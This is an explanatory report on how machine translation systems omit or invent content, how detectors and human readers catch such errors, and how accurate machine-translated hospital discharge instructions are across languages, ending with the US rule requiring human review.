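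Suppose the medicine leaflet has been translated as "Do not take the tablets", leaving out the milk. With the full German source, the model might give the end token after "tablets" a probability of only 0.2, because *mit Milch* is still untranslated. If each of the five words has a probability of 0.95, the average score is −0.31. Without *mit Milch* in the source, the end token's probability might rise to 0.9 and the average score to −0.06. Because the score is higher without *mit Milch*, the detector would report that phrase as missing from the translation.

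The method finds additions by swapping the source and target languages and deleting phrases from the translation. According to *With a Little Help from the Authors* (2023), which reproduces the human evaluation of the method, the method outputs the type of error and the affected phrase.

The developers tested their method on translations that professional annotators had marked for errors, and compared it with a detector trained on artificial omissions and additions. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, and recall is the share of omissions found.

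| Language pair and method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| English–German, contrastive conditioning | 22.3% | 18.8% |
| English–German, trained detector | 40.3% | 6.1% |
| Chinese–English, contrastive conditioning | 25.8% | 62.0% |
| Chinese–English, trained detector | 49.6% | 9.4% |

The trained detector did well on artificial errors but missed more than nine in ten real omissions. Contrastive conditioning found more, though about three-quarters of its alarms were false. For additions, its precision was only 4.0 per cent in English–German and 1.7 per cent in Chinese–English. Differences in sentence structure between the languages caused some of the false alarms. A few alarms counted as false were omissions that all three annotators had overlooked, so the true precision for omissions is somewhat higher.

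The standard version has a serious gap in detecting dropped negation. It tests only phrases that contain a noun, main verb, adjective, number, adverb or interjection. Programs that label parts of speech normally class "not" as a particle, so the detector would never test deleting it alone. The method should work for negation if it included that word, since "Take the tablets with milk" becomes much more probable once *nicht* is deleted from the source.

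Word linking is a more direct approach. Ordinary linking programs are designed for correct translations, so they tend to link even words that have no counterpart. *OTTAWA* (Huang, Ghaddar and colleagues, 2024) adds an artificial "null" word for unmatched words to link to, normally placed at the median distance between the source and target words. An output word that links to null may be invented, and a source word that does may have been left out of the translation. The detector can therefore distinguish hallucinations from omissions, which most earlier methods could not do. On HalOmi it performed about as well as the best earlier methods.

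In August 2026, Wastl and colleagues extended word linking from sentences to whole documents. A long text contains many repeated names and small words, so a program can easily link a word to the wrong passage. Their method narrows the search:

1. An embedding model represents every token in both documents as a list of numbers, and the program calculates the similarity of every possible pair.
2. The program divides this table of similarities into four large blocks and averages each one.
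3. It keeps the blocks that match best, along with their neighbours, and blanks out the others.
4. It halves the size of the blocks and repeats the process until it reaches single tokens.
5. Each token's suspicion score is 1 minus its highest remaining similarity to any token in the other document.

For example, if the closest match for *nicht* in the English had a similarity of 0.35, *nicht* would score 0.65. The researchers tested the method on output from the 2024 translation contest.

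| AUC on whole documents | Without narrowing | With narrowing |
|---|---|---|
| English–German omissions | 83.1% | 86.7% |
| English–German additions | 84.3% | 86.3% |
| Japanese–Chinese omissions | 73.3% | 78.8% |
| Japanese–Chinese additions | 76.3% | 77.1% |

They also asked GPT-5.4-mini to link words. It was competitive on single sentences in some language pairs, but on whole documents its error rate was at least 93.5 per cent in all six pairs. The prompt was simple and contained only one example, so a better prompt might help. The test did not measure how well the model would judge a document's faithfulness if asked directly.

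### When only one translation in 3,000 is a hallucination

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when failures are rare. Suppose a service produces 300,000 translations, including 100 hallucinations, and a detector catches 95 per cent of the hallucinations but wrongly flags 1 per cent of the other translations. It would flag 95 hallucinations and 2,999 translations that are not hallucinations.

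| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinations | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Other translations | 2,999 | 296,901 | 299,900 |
| Total | 3,094 | 296,906 | 300,000 |

Only 95 of the 3,094 alarms, or 3 per cent, are real. A user who saw a warning each time would soon learn to ignore it. But the same detector would be very useful to a reviewer. At 22 seconds a passage, checking the flagged translations would take about 19 hours, compared with more than 1,800 hours for checking every translation.

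Real detectors fall well short of these invented rates, as the German–English collection shows. About one translation in ten was a hallucination, which should have made high precision much easier to achieve. Yet with the cut-off set to catch 90 per cent of the hallucinations, only 26 per cent of the translations LaBSE flagged were hallucinations. However, the collection consisted of translations that already looked suspicious, so a random sample would contain fewer confusing cases as well as fewer hallucinations.

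The problem of false alarms is worse for single words. A detector with an AUC of about 87 per cent might catch 78 per cent of omitted words while wrongly flagging 22 per cent of the rest. If one source word in 500 is missing from the translation, fewer than one in 100 flagged words would be a real omission.

A second detector can remove many false alarms. If it had the same error rates as the first and made its mistakes independently, about 90 hallucinations and 30 other translations would fail both tests, so three-quarters of the remaining alarms would be real. Guerreiro and colleagues found some support for this, because several methods usually flagged the same hallucinations, while most of the correct translations had been flagged by only one. But the second detector also has to be good at detecting hallucinations. Keeping only the translations that COMET-QE also flagged would have discarded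 nearly 80 per cent of the hallucinations found using probability.

False alarms also matter less if the system responds by translating the sentence again. Guerreiro and colleagues took 200 translations with low probability scores and generated ten alternatives for each by randomly switching off parts of the network. They then used COMET-QE to choose the best alternative, which it did well despite being a poor detector. The share of correct translations rose from 33 to 85 per cent, and the hallucination rate fell by about two thirds. Almost all the originally correct translations stayed correct. Fully detached hallucinations were the hardest to repair.

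### Whether detection has kept pace

Detectors have improved, but probably not as fast as hallucinations have become rarer. With the error rates in the example, 49 per cent of alarms would be real if one translation in 100 were a hallucination. If only one in 3,000 were, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 1 per cent to about 0.03 per cent to keep the same precision. Neither of the 2025–2026 studies reports a rate that low. M2PO's better correlations come from a small NLLB model's translations, which were selected to include many failures, so they do not show how often the judges would raise false alarms on a recent model's ordinary output.

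The results from the 2024 contest are closer to current use. The best AUC for omissions was 86.9 per cent, on separate passages rather than whole documents. Earlier methods had reached nearly 99 per cent on fully detached hallucinations. The remaining errors are rarer and also harder to detect, because a translation with one missing phrase still resembles its source. For now, these detectors are better suited to choosing which translations people should check than to certifying that a translation is faithful.

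## Whether readers notice the errors

If detectors are mainly used to choose which translations people should check, catching errors depends largely on what those people notice, which varies with the languages they know. Someone reading foreign news sees only the translation, while a reviser can compare it with the source. A doctor who gives a patient translated instructions knows what the source says but may not be able to read the translation.

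### Readers who see only the translation

*Fluency Over Adequacy* reports a survey of 89 American adults, about half of them unfamiliar with machine translation. Each read five news translations, supposedly from one system, and rated their trust in the system before and after seeing a human translation of each passage. Only the fourth translation differed between groups. A control group of 29 people saw another good translation, 32 saw a clumsy one that kept more of the meaning than its style suggested, and 28 saw a readable one with the wrong meaning.

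The clumsy translation lowered average trust in the system from 3.50 to 2.31, though trust recovered as soon as people saw another good translation. The misleading translation lowered it by only 0.21, not significantly different from the change in the control group. People's trust in the misleading translation itself averaged 3.00 before they saw the human version and 3.11 afterwards.

The last result is the strangest, because the human version should have exposed the error. Everyone in the misleading group had absorbed the wrong meaning, since they had all answered a comprehension question according to it. But Martindale and Carpuat didn't repeat the question afterwards, and some people may not have realised that the two versions disagreed. Being wrong also had no consequences for them.

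The survey was a pilot with one example of each kind of error. Only 28 people saw the misleading translation, so the true change in their trust could have been anything from a fall of about 0.8 to a rise of about 0.4. The groups also differed at the start, when 57 per cent of the misleading group had a positive opinion of machine translation, compared with 31 per cent of those who saw the clumsy version. The survey is decent evidence that clumsy language reduces trust in a system, but it cannot show how often people believe a misleading translation.

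In *Relations between comprehensibility and adequacy errors in machine translation output*, Popović (2020) measured more directly how many errors readers miss. Google, Bing and Amazon's online systems translated 222 English film and product reviews into Croatian and Serbian. Native speakers read only the translations and marked whatever they could not understand. About two weeks later, they compared the same texts with the English and marked errors of meaning. The table shows how they had reacted, in the first reading, to the 1,963 words that turned out to be seriously wrong.

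| First reading, without the source | Seriously wrong words |
|---|---|
| Noticed no problem | 588 (30%) |
| Noticed a minor problem | 490 (25%) |
| Could not understand the word or passage | 885 (45%) |

In one review, the ghost of a mummy was mistranslated as the ghost of somebody's mother, which makes sense in a film. Ambiguous words like "mummy" were the most common cause of errors that readers missed, but they were equally common among the errors that readers found incomprehensible, so the type of error did not reliably predict whether readers would notice it.

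Readers also failed to understand a good deal of correct text. Of the 1,887 words they could not understand, only 47 per cent were seriously wrong and 35 per cent were entirely correct. Readers often could not understand the correct words because an error nearby had made the whole sentence confusing.

They did much worse with omissions. Of all the places where they marked something as missing, they marked 71.5 per cent only when they compared the translation with the English, and 9.3 per cent in both readings. In the other 19.2 per cent, they had suspected a gap where nothing was missing. Without the English, they therefore noticed only about one real omission in nine, and two-thirds of their suspicions were wrong. The annotator in the English–Dutch study, who knew that something was missing, found 31 per cent of the neural system's omissions evident.

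The readers in Popović's study were researchers and students of computational linguistics who knew English well and were looking for faults. They could sometimes have guessed the English behind an odd phrase, so ordinary readers would probably notice fewer errors. The study did not include older systems, so it cannot show whether errors had become harder to notice.

### Revisers who know both languages

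A reviser can find any error by comparing the translation with its source, but only by paying attention to the right words. *The impact of Google Neural Machine Translation on Post-editing by student translators* (Yamada, 2019) repeated a 2014 experiment in which Japanese students corrected Google's statistical translation of a 486-word English passage about Steve Jobs. This time, 28 students corrected Google's neural translation of the same passage.

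| | Statistical | Neural |
|---|---|---|
| Major errors before correction | 31 | 10 |
| Share that students corrected | 78% | 68% |
| Average number left | 6.9 | 3.2 |

The early warnings left open whether neural systems make fewer *unnoticed* errors as well as fewer errors overall. The neural system did for these students, who corrected a smaller share of its errors but still left fewer than half as many in the finished text as with the other system.

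It is less clear whether each neural error was harder to spot. Yamada thought so, because the neural system made the kinds of mistakes the students themselves made, whereas the statistical one left words untranslated or got the grammar wrong. But he also concluded that the correction rates did not differ significantly. The two experiments used different students, and the neural rate was based on only ten errors in one passage, so a single difficult error could change it a good deal.

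Two sentences accounted for 52 per cent of the errors that students left in the neural version. In one, the system translated "turned to" into Japanese as "moved to", where an executive had turned to the company NeXT for help. In the other, it translated "credited" as "became a member", where Jobs was credited as a film's executive producer. The same two sentences had caused the most trouble in the statistical version, so a simpler explanation may be that the neural system had removed many of the easy errors and left the difficult ones.

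Revisers may correct a smaller share of a new system's errors even if no error has become harder to see. In a hypothetical case, an old system makes 20 easy errors, of which revisers correct 90 per cent, and 10 difficult ones, of which they correct half, so they correct 77 per cent overall. If a new system makes only the 10 difficult errors, the rate drops to 50 per cent.

The two sentences also show that noticing an error is different from correcting it. Students changed little in the sentence about NeXT, so most probably overlooked the mistake. They edited the sentence about the film more than average, but some only replaced "became a member" with "invested money".

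Professional translators reported a similar difficulty. The European Commission's Slovene translation department made neural output its default in July 2018. Arnejšek and Unk (2020) report in *Multidimensional assessment of the eTranslation output for English–Slovene* that all 43 translators who replied to a survey that November preferred it to the statistical output they had used before. The translators found neural errors harder to spot than statistical ones, though the statistical errors were so numerous that they missed some of those too. They also trusted the neural output more, and Arnejšek and Unk warn that this trust and the less obvious errors could both lead to oversights.

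The department collected the errors its translators reported. The neural system sometimes dropped a "not", reversing the meaning, or left out whole parts of sentences. It turned "requirements on SMEs" (small and medium-sized enterprises) into requirements *of* SMEs, and "Cypriot" into "European". Other errors were obvious, such as translating the dash at the start of a list item as the name "Barbara".

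This list contains only errors that somebody noticed, and a later check had a similar limitation. In April 2019 the department's quality officer compared the neural output for 20 pages with the final human translations and marked 120 major mistranslations and 12 major omissions. If a translator had accepted an error from the neural output, the comparison would not reveal it, because the error would be in both texts. The check therefore shows that the raw output needed a lot of correction, but not how many errors remained in the final translations.

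### Doctors who cannot read the translation

Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues (2023), in *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation*, tested two aids for people deciding whether to use a translation they cannot read. They took 28 sentences from discharge instructions given to emergency patients at a San Francisco hospital and translated them into Chinese with Google Translate. Three bilingual physicians judged 15 of the translations adequate and 13 inadequate, and rated the risk to a patient.

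Another 65 physicians, none of whom knew Chinese, decided whether they would give each translation to a patient and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. They first judged all the sentences without help. Then 30 of them judged the same sentences with a quality estimate, which classed each translation as consistent with the source, keeping most of the meaning, or missing significant parts. The other 35 judged them with a back-translation of the Chinese into English by Google Translate.

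The researchers scored each physician's decisions by accuracy and confidence together:

score = average of (+ confidence / 5 if right, − confidence / 5 if wrong)

A confident mistake lowers the score more than a hesitant one. The average score rose significantly with quality estimates, from 11.2% to 19.6%, but only from 7.9% to 8.6% with back-translation. All of these scores are low, since a physician who was always right and fully confident would score 100%.

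The results were very different for the more dangerous translations. For some of the sentences, the table gives the share of physicians who made the right decision.

| Subject of the sentence | Risk of the translation | Back-translation | Quality estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epilepsy drugs to resume | Life-threatening | 97% | 80% |
| Doses of two antibiotics | High | 94% | 53% |
| Surgeons drained the knee | High | 91% | 37% |
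| Drink fluids today | Moderate | 89% | 40% |
| Cause of a fainting fit | Moderate | 80% | 23% |
| Painkillers to avoid | Mild | 31% | 23% |

The quality estimates were partly to blame. They came from COMET-QE, which had also missed most fully detached hallucinations in earlier tests. Of the nine translations with at least a moderate risk, it placed two in the best class and five in the middle one. It put the life-threatening translation in the worst class, and most physicians followed that warning.

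Back-translation may have helped partly by making physicians suspicious of every translation. Those who used it did better than those with quality estimates on inadequate translations, but worse on adequate ones. A physician who rejected all 28 would have caught every bad translation, but would also have withheld 15 useful ones. Afterwards, the back-translation group rated their confidence in using Google Translate at work at 1.6 out of 5. Withholding some useful translations may be justified in an emergency department, but it doesn't mean physicians can tell good translations from bad.

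The physicians made these decisions in a survey, and the researchers told them to assume that an interpreter had already gone through the instructions with the patient. The sample also contained more errors than usual because the researchers chose difficult sentences. The physicians said they most wanted a simple verdict on whether a translation was correct, an explanation of where the errors were, and error categories relevant to medicine. Current detectors would struggle to provide the first two without many false alarms.

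### How back-translation can hide an error

Back-translation involves two translations, either of which can go wrong, and the user sees only the second. The table below shows Slovene examples from Arnejšek and Unk's list and the likely result of translating each one back. The last row is from the physicians' survey.

| English source | Translation | English after back-translation | What the user concludes |
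|---|---|---|---|
| "Slavery" | Wrong: *slovanski*, "Slavic" | "Slavic" | There is an error |
| "Swings" in statistics | Wrong: *gugalnice*, playground swings | "Swings" | All is well |
| "Service" of court documents | Wrong: *storitev*, a service one pays for | "Service" | All is well |
| "You were in the hospital because you had a loss of consciousness …" | Chinese | "You are in the hospital because you lose consciousness …" | Something may be wrong |

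"Swings" and "service" each have two meanings in English, and Slovene has a different word for each meaning. The first translation uses the Slovene word for the wrong meaning, but translating it back into English gives the original word, so the user has no reason to suspect an error. This is a serious weakness, because ambiguous words were also the most common source of the errors that Popović's readers missed.

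A neural system writes fluently even from poor input, so it can also turn a garbled translation back into good English, while the patient still gets the garbled version. Conversely, a correct translation can come back with a new mistake, causing a false alarm. In the hospital example, the past tense may have been lost only in the translation back into English, because Chinese verbs do not mark tense.

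Back-translation should be better at exposing a lost negation. If "do not take the tablets with milk" loses its "not" in translation, the "not" will normally be missing from the back-translation too, and a doctor who knows the instruction will notice. This would fit the physicians' success in spotting dangerous errors, although the published examples do not show which of those errors involved negation.

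Mehandru and colleagues also describe a 2021 experiment by Zouhar and colleagues in which people used machine translation to book a hotel room. Back-translation made them much more confident but did not improve the translations. These users could change their message until the back-translated English looked right, whereas the physicians could only accept or reject a translation.

### What translators said in 2026

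Carol Bereuter, the medical translator whose example of a thousandfold overdose Realtid relayed from the BBC, said that better prose had made errors harder to find. Ara Balears' newspaper report *Now I do believe that machines can affect my profession* (2026) also describes recent machine translations as more fluid and their errors as less visible. It quotes Jean-François Cuennet, a translator with more than 30 years' experience, who remembers when Google Translate was too bad to worry about.

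The Slovene department made this complaint about neural translation in 2018, and in 2014 Yamada had already blamed improved fluency for the difficulty of correcting statistical output. Errors may have become harder to see with each generation of systems, or translators may have this impression because the obvious errors disappeared while the rest stayed as hard to see as before.

Some readers notice the errors easily. In *Imre Kaas*, a commentary for Estonian radio, Kaas complains of strange sentences on almost every page of a translated science book. The translation called the late Stephen Hawking *hiline*, the Estonian for "late" in the sense of "not on time", and described the Moon's soil as fond of the Earth. Kaas suspects that AI translated the book but says an inexperienced translator could be responsible. If he is right, fluency still depends heavily on the language and the system.

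Better drafts could also give revisers more time to look for errors. The Wikipedia translators described in *Ten thousand translated articles* switched from conventional machine translation to language models. Their founder says they then spent less time rewriting awkward sentences and more time checking facts and citations.

None of these accounts measures how many errors get past a reader, and the experiments that did so used older systems. AUSIT, the Australian institute for translators and interpreters, quotes academics who call the output of free systems "misleadingly fluent" and cite Martindale and Carpuat's pilot, which used translations from 2016. To test the claim properly, researchers could have systems from different years translate the same texts, ask experts to identify every error, and then give the translations to comparable groups of revisers. They would need to match the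 errors by type and difficulty, or the newer systems' errors could again seem better hidden simply because those systems no longer make the easy ones.

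## Medical instructions and conversations with patients

Patients leaving a hospital take home discharge instructions, which cover their diagnosis, the medicines to take or stop, and the symptoms that mean they should return. Most studies of how accurately machines translate these instructions also had clinicians or translators rate how much harm each error could do, but did not follow patients to see whether anyone was harmed.

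### Ten phrases in 26 languages

In 2014, when Google Translate was still a statistical system, Sumant Patil and Patrick Davies of Nottingham Children's Hospital ran a well-known test of it. According to Scientific American's *When Patient and Doc Speak Different Languages, Google Translate Can Help--or Hinder*, they used it to translate ten common statements, such as "your wife is stable", into 26 languages, and native speakers translated the results back into English. Freedman, in *How accurate is Google Translate?*, reports that 57.7 per cent of the 260 phrases kept their meaning. The figure was 74 per cent for Western European languages and 45 per cent for African ones, with Swahili the lowest of all.

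The worst error was in Swahili, where "your child is fitting" (having a seizure) was translated as "your child is dead", according to The Irish Times' *An Irishman's Diary*. In a Marathi example from Proto (2019), a husband's cardiac arrest became an "imprisonment of heart". A Marathi speaker would probably suspect a mistake, but a parent has no reason to doubt a plain statement that a child has died. Believable false translations were therefore already a medical risk before neural systems were introduced.

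Human translators make dangerous errors too. Chen, Acosta and Barry (2016), in *Evaluating the Accuracy of Google Translate for Diabetes Education Material*, compared Google Translate with a professional translator in each of two languages. The professional was much more accurate in Chinese but not significantly better in Spanish, where one of the professional's sentences could have harmed patients. A machine's error rate therefore means little without a professional's rate on the same text, which many later studies did not measure.

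### Emergency instructions in Spanish and Chinese

In *Assessing the Use of Google Translate for Spanish and Chinese Translations*, Khoong, Steinbrook and colleagues (2019) tested Google Translate on 100 sets of emergency department instructions. Google had already switched to neural translation by then. Translators put Google's Spanish and Chinese back into English. Two clinicians then judged each of the 647 sentences, and a third settled disagreements.

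| | Spanish | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 594 (92%) | 522 (81%) |
| Inaccurate | 53 (8%) | 125 (19%) |
| Inaccurate and potentially harmful | 15 (2%) | 50 (8%) |

The 2 and 8 per cent are shares of all sentences, though a University of California news story by Laura Kurtzman gives them as shares of the inaccurate translations. Of the inaccurate translations, 28 per cent in Spanish and 40 per cent in Chinese were potentially harmful. The rates also look higher when counted by patient. Across the 100 sets of instructions, there was one potentially harmful sentence for every two sets in Chinese and about one for every seven in Spanish.

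### Seven languages in Los Angeles

In *A Pragmatic Assessment of Google Translate for Emergency Department Instructions*, Taira, Kreger and colleagues (2021) used 20 bilingual volunteers who did not work in health care or translation. The volunteers read Google's translations of 20 common instructions in their native language and explained them aloud in English, while a researcher recorded whether the intended meaning was preserved.

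| Language | Volunteers | Meaning kept | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 5 | 94% | 87–98% |
| Tagalog | 4 | 90% | 80–96% |
| Korean | 2 | 82.5% | 67–93% |
| Chinese | 3 | 81.7% | 70–91% |
| Vietnamese | 2 | 77.5% | 62–89% |
| Farsi | 2 | 67.5% | 51–81% |
| Armenian | 2 | 55% | 38–71% |

The Spanish and Chinese results are close to those of Khoong and colleagues, which suggests that lay readers and professionals agree fairly well. The differences between languages in the middle of the table could easily be due to chance, but the gap between Spanish and Armenian is too large to be explained that way. The volunteers read English and had lived in the United States for more than 20 years on average, so new immigrants would probably understand less.

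Google's output ran the Farsi text from left to right, although Farsi is written from right to left, and the first volunteer could not read it. A doctor who doesn't know the language could have printed the page without noticing the error.

### What makes an error dangerous

In one instruction about pain relief, Google's Armenian translation replaced ibuprofen with an anti-tank missile. A patient would question that, but a Chinese error in the same study was less obvious. The English instruction was to stop taking Coumadin, a blood thinner, because its level was too high. The translation replaced Coumadin with soybean, so a patient could follow it exactly and keep taking the drug.

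Khoong and colleagues published examples with their ratings. The translations in the table are all Chinese. Each rating applies to the complete sentence in the study, and some of those sentences contained other errors.

| English | Meaning of the translation | Potential harm |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the kidney medicine until you speak to your kidney doctor | Keep taking it until you speak to the doctor | Life-threatening |
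| Get refills from your doctor tomorrow, and seek immediate care for confusion, severe pain or vomiting | If you have these symptoms, get refills from your doctor tomorrow and seek treatment immediately | Clinically significant |
| Valium 5 mg every 8 hours for muscle spasms | Every 8 hours take 5 mg muscle spasm | Clinically significant |
| You were seen in the ED | You came to the education department | Not significant |

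The first error comes from hospital jargon. To "hold" a medicine is to stop taking it for a while, but "hold" more often means to keep something. The translation reverses the instruction even though no "not" was dropped, and it reads like ordinary medical advice. The third translation keeps the dose but not the drug's name, so a check that only compared numbers would miss the error.

When the English sentences had spelling or grammar mistakes, Google mistranslated 41 per cent of them into Chinese, compared with 19 per cent of all sentences, and clinicians rated a quarter of them potentially harmful. After the researchers adjusted for other features of the sentences, these mistakes were the only feature clearly linked to inaccuracy, with odds 2.6 times as high in both languages. Among sentences about medicines, 26 per cent of the Chinese translations were inaccurate and 16 per cent were potentially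 harmful.

Doctors can avoid some of these errors by changing how they write. Replacing "hold" with "do not take" would remove the jargon but make the instruction depend on a "not", which neural systems sometimes drop. "Stop taking" avoids both problems. But a doctor would have to know which familiar words cause trouble, and some of them are ordinary words. Kurtzman reports that Google translated "skip a meal" into Chinese as "jump over" a meal.

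Omissions can be just as serious. An entry in a treatment plan from a Seattle children's hospital said that a child who felt unwell needed rescue medicine as well as the usual medicines. The machine translation kept the part about feeling unwell but left out the treatment. The study that reported this error gave it the worst possible score, although the rest of the sentence was correct.

A translation can also preserve the meaning but be hard for patients to use. *Assessment of Artificial Intelligence-based Translation Tools for Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* (Wu, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) describes an English abbreviation for a medical condition that Google correctly replaced with the Portuguese one, but the reviewing translator objected that Brazilian patients do not recognise such abbreviations. Reviewers also wanted medicines to keep their English names, so that patients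 could identify them at an American pharmacy.

### Language models by language

Language models have done well in Spanish. Carreras Tartak, Brewster and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Spanish Translations of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions*, had Claude 3.5 Sonnet translate 100 sets of real instructions, after refining their prompt on other samples. Two doctors and two medical interpreters rated the translations from 1 to 5, and the averages for completeness and the absence of harmful errors both rounded to 5.0. Only one translation received a score of 3 or less, from a reviewer who disliked its term for "concussion", which the other reviewers accepted as a regional variant. The study had no human translations for comparison, and 100 sets are too few to measure rare failures.

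The results for other languages are worse and less consistent. Medical Xpress (2024) reports a comparison of ChatGPT, Google Translate and professional translators on instructions for children's families. In Haitian Creole, 33.3 per cent of ChatGPT's translations had potentially significant clinical errors, compared with 23.3 per cent of Google's and 8.3 per cent of the professionals'. In Spanish and Portuguese, both tools were about as good as the professionals.

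Studies of the same language have also disagreed. *A Comparative assessment of ChatGPT vs. Google Translate* (Rao, McGee and Seideman, 2024) tested urology instructions and found that ChatGPT mistranslated 24.2 per cent of sentences into Vietnamese, compared with 10.6 per cent for Google. Wu and colleagues tested the versions available in September 2024 and found almost no difference in Vietnamese, where both averaged 3.69 out of 5. But they used only four short texts, and one translator judged each language.

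Their harm ratings also need careful interpretation. Both Google and Microsoft's Copilot produced potentially harmful translations in Albanian and Portuguese, while ChatGPT-4 produced none. But ChatGPT's Albanian version of the instructions for a pregnant patient with bleeding dropped "fetal" from "fetal heart rate". The reviewer recorded the omission but did not count it as harmful.

The clearest sign of progress comes from Khoong's group. In *Evaluation of the accuracy and safety of machine translation* (2025), Kong, Fernandez and colleagues report that ChatGPT-4 and Google Translate both translated at least 90 per cent of sentences accurately into Spanish and Chinese. The review *Beyond translation* gives the Russian figures as about 89 per cent for ChatGPT and 80 per cent for Google, and adds that no more than 6 per cent of instruction sets contained potentially harmful errors. The 2019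 study had found one potentially harmful Chinese sentence for every two sets. The two studies used different instructions, so the size of the improvement is uncertain, but some improvement is very likely.

### How professional translators compare

Martos, Fields and colleagues (2025) found a much less favourable result at Seattle Children's Hospital in *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions*. They tested a neural system from Microsoft instead of a language model, partly because the hospital's informatics leaders feared that a language model would hallucinate. They divided 34 real sets of instructions into 148 sections of 30 to 80 words. Other professional translators scored the machine and professional translations without knowing which were which.

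The table shows how many sections and complete sets had at least one error that could harm a patient, impair care or delay it.

| Language | Sections, machine | Sections, professional | Complete sets, machine | Complete sets, professional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 7% | 7% | 24% | 12% |
| Vietnamese | 41% | 14% | 82% | 38% |
| Chinese | 52% | 20% | 88% | 59% |
| Somali | 92% | 13% | 97% | 32% |

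Part of the gap between the Chinese figure of 52 per cent and Kong and colleagues' sentence accuracy of at least 90 per cent comes from measuring sections rather than sentences. If a section has four sentences and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of being inaccurate, the chance of at least one inaccurate sentence is 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34 per cent. The systems were also different, and the Seattle reviewers were evidently strict, since they found errors that could affect care in 59 per cent of the professionals' Chinese sets. The comparison with professionals is therefore more informative than the raw rates. The machine matched the professionals in Spanish, but produced two to three times as many inaccurate sections in Chinese and Vietnamese, and seven times as many in Somali.

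These translations do not fit the usual picture of fluent but unfaithful output, because they fell further behind professional translations in fluency than in adequacy. Across the four languages, the gaps were 0.92 and 0.74 points out of 5. Many of the errors may therefore have come with awkward wording that would make a reader suspicious, but patients were not asked whether they noticed.

### Correcting the machine's draft

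A hospital can also have a professional correct a machine translation. *Evaluating human-in-the-loop strategies for artificial intelligence-enabled translation of patient discharge instructions* (Brewster, Tse and colleagues, 2025) compared this method with uncorrected ChatGPT-4o output and with professional translation from scratch. The study used 20 texts, averaging about 75 words, in six languages. Forty-two linguists, clinicians and family caregivers rated the translations without knowing how each had been made.

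ChatGPT alone did worst in Armenian and Somali. In Armenian, it averaged 2.4 out of 5 for overall quality, compared with 3.6 for the professionals and 3.9 for the corrected versions. In Bengali, which machine translation has often handled poorly, ChatGPT scored 3.6 and the professionals 3.5. Across all the languages, raters preferred the corrected version 46.5 per cent of the time and the professional one 28.4 per cent.

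| Language | Minutes to translate from scratch | Minutes to correct ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 18.0 | 3.5 |
| Armenian | 13.0 | 11.2 |
| Bengali | 13.5 | 7.5 |
| Chinese | 18.8 | 7.4 |
| Somali | 21.0 | 3.9 |
| Spanish | 16.5 | 9.0 |

ChatGPT's drafts were poor in both Armenian and Somali, but linguists took 11.2 minutes to correct an Armenian draft and only 3.9 to correct a Somali one. The corrected Armenian translations were better than the professional ones. The corrected Somali translations scored lower than the professional ones for adequacy and fluency, though their overall quality was similar. The Somali linguists may have accepted errors that they would have caught by comparing the drafts with the English more slowly. Brewster and colleagues did not test this explanation, but revisers in other experiments also left errors in machine drafts.

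### Conversations

People in a conversation can ask each other to repeat or explain, but a mistranslation can shape the next question before anyone notices it. *Language Translation Apps in Health Care Settings* describes a test by Beh and Canty, who simulated a pre-anaesthetic consultation between an English-speaking doctor and a Mandarin-speaking patient. An anaesthetist fluent in both languages judged Google's translations accurate for 72 per cent of the 24 English phrases and 67 per cent of the 13 Mandarin ones. Short, simple phrases and slow, clear speech improved the results.

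Errors in translating what a patient says have different consequences from errors in translating written instructions. A doctor who receives a mistranslated answer about an allergy may act on it immediately, and the patient cannot see the English the doctor relied on. Jeffrey Jackson, an American doctor quoted by Proto, also worried that Google would lose nuance if he asked a Hmong speaker personal or culturally sensitive questions.

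*Beyond translation* reports that even imperfect machine interpretation often reassures patients, while clinicians worry about errors. Reassurance matters to a frightened patient, but it does not show that the translation was accurate.

### What patients understand

*Comprehension of medication-related information translated from Japanese to Southeast Asian Languages* tested understanding directly. The researchers used Google Translate to put pharmacists' information about medicines into Thai, Indonesian, Vietnamese and Burmese. Participants rated the translations on a five-point scale and answered questions about simulated cases. The ratings did not match what participants understood. The Indonesian translations received some of the higher ratings, yet Indonesians tended to choose wrong answers more often than the other groups. The study did not find the safety benefit the researchers had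 expected.

This is a reason to be cautious about the accuracy studies, which mostly relied on ratings by bilingual reviewers. These reviewers can mark a translation as clear because they have the English fresh in mind. Neither the result nor the reviewers' harm ratings can show how many patients take a medicine wrongly. A patient may ignore a wrong instruction, ask a pharmacist about it or follow it without ill effects. An error that reviewers considered minor could also lead someone to miss an important appointment.

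### The American rule on human review

In the United States, Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. A rule issued under it in May 2024 requires a qualified human translator to review a machine translation if the text is critical to a patient's rights, benefits or access to care, if accuracy is essential, or if the source contains complex, non-literal or technical language. Most discharge instructions seem to meet at least one of these conditions. When the law requires interpretation for a conversation, the provider must offer a qualified interpreter.

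The rule was still in the federal regulations as of 20 July 2026 (eCFR, *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency*). The National Health Law Program (2025) also treats it as in force, and notes that the law covers unintentional as well as intentional discrimination.

The health department justified the requirement by saying that "all studies" it had reviewed found unacceptable error rates, according to Slator's *US Health Agency Set to Mandate Machine Translation Post-Editing for ‘Critical Text’*. That overstates the published case against machine translation, since Khoong and colleagues had concluded in 2019 that doctors could use Google Translate with precautions. But they also found that 8 per cent of the Chinese sentences were potentially harmful, which is still a good argument for review.

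The timing of the review is less clear. According to McDermott Will & Emery's *HHS Letter Reiterates Expectations for Language Accessibility*, the department's civil rights office said that a translator must review critical documents "as soon as practicable". A patient sent home at midnight may follow the wrong instructions before a translator corrects them the next morning. Mondaq's *AI in Healthcare Translation and Interpretive Services* calls the federal framework ambiguous and notes that states have their own disclosure and review requirements.

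### When the alternative is no translation

Many patients never receive a professional translation, so comparing machine translation with professional translators can understate how useful it is in practice. Wu and colleagues cite a study in which only 8 per cent of patients who preferred another language received discharge instructions in that language. Khoong told Kurtzman that Google Translate was "definitely more useful than not providing anything at all".

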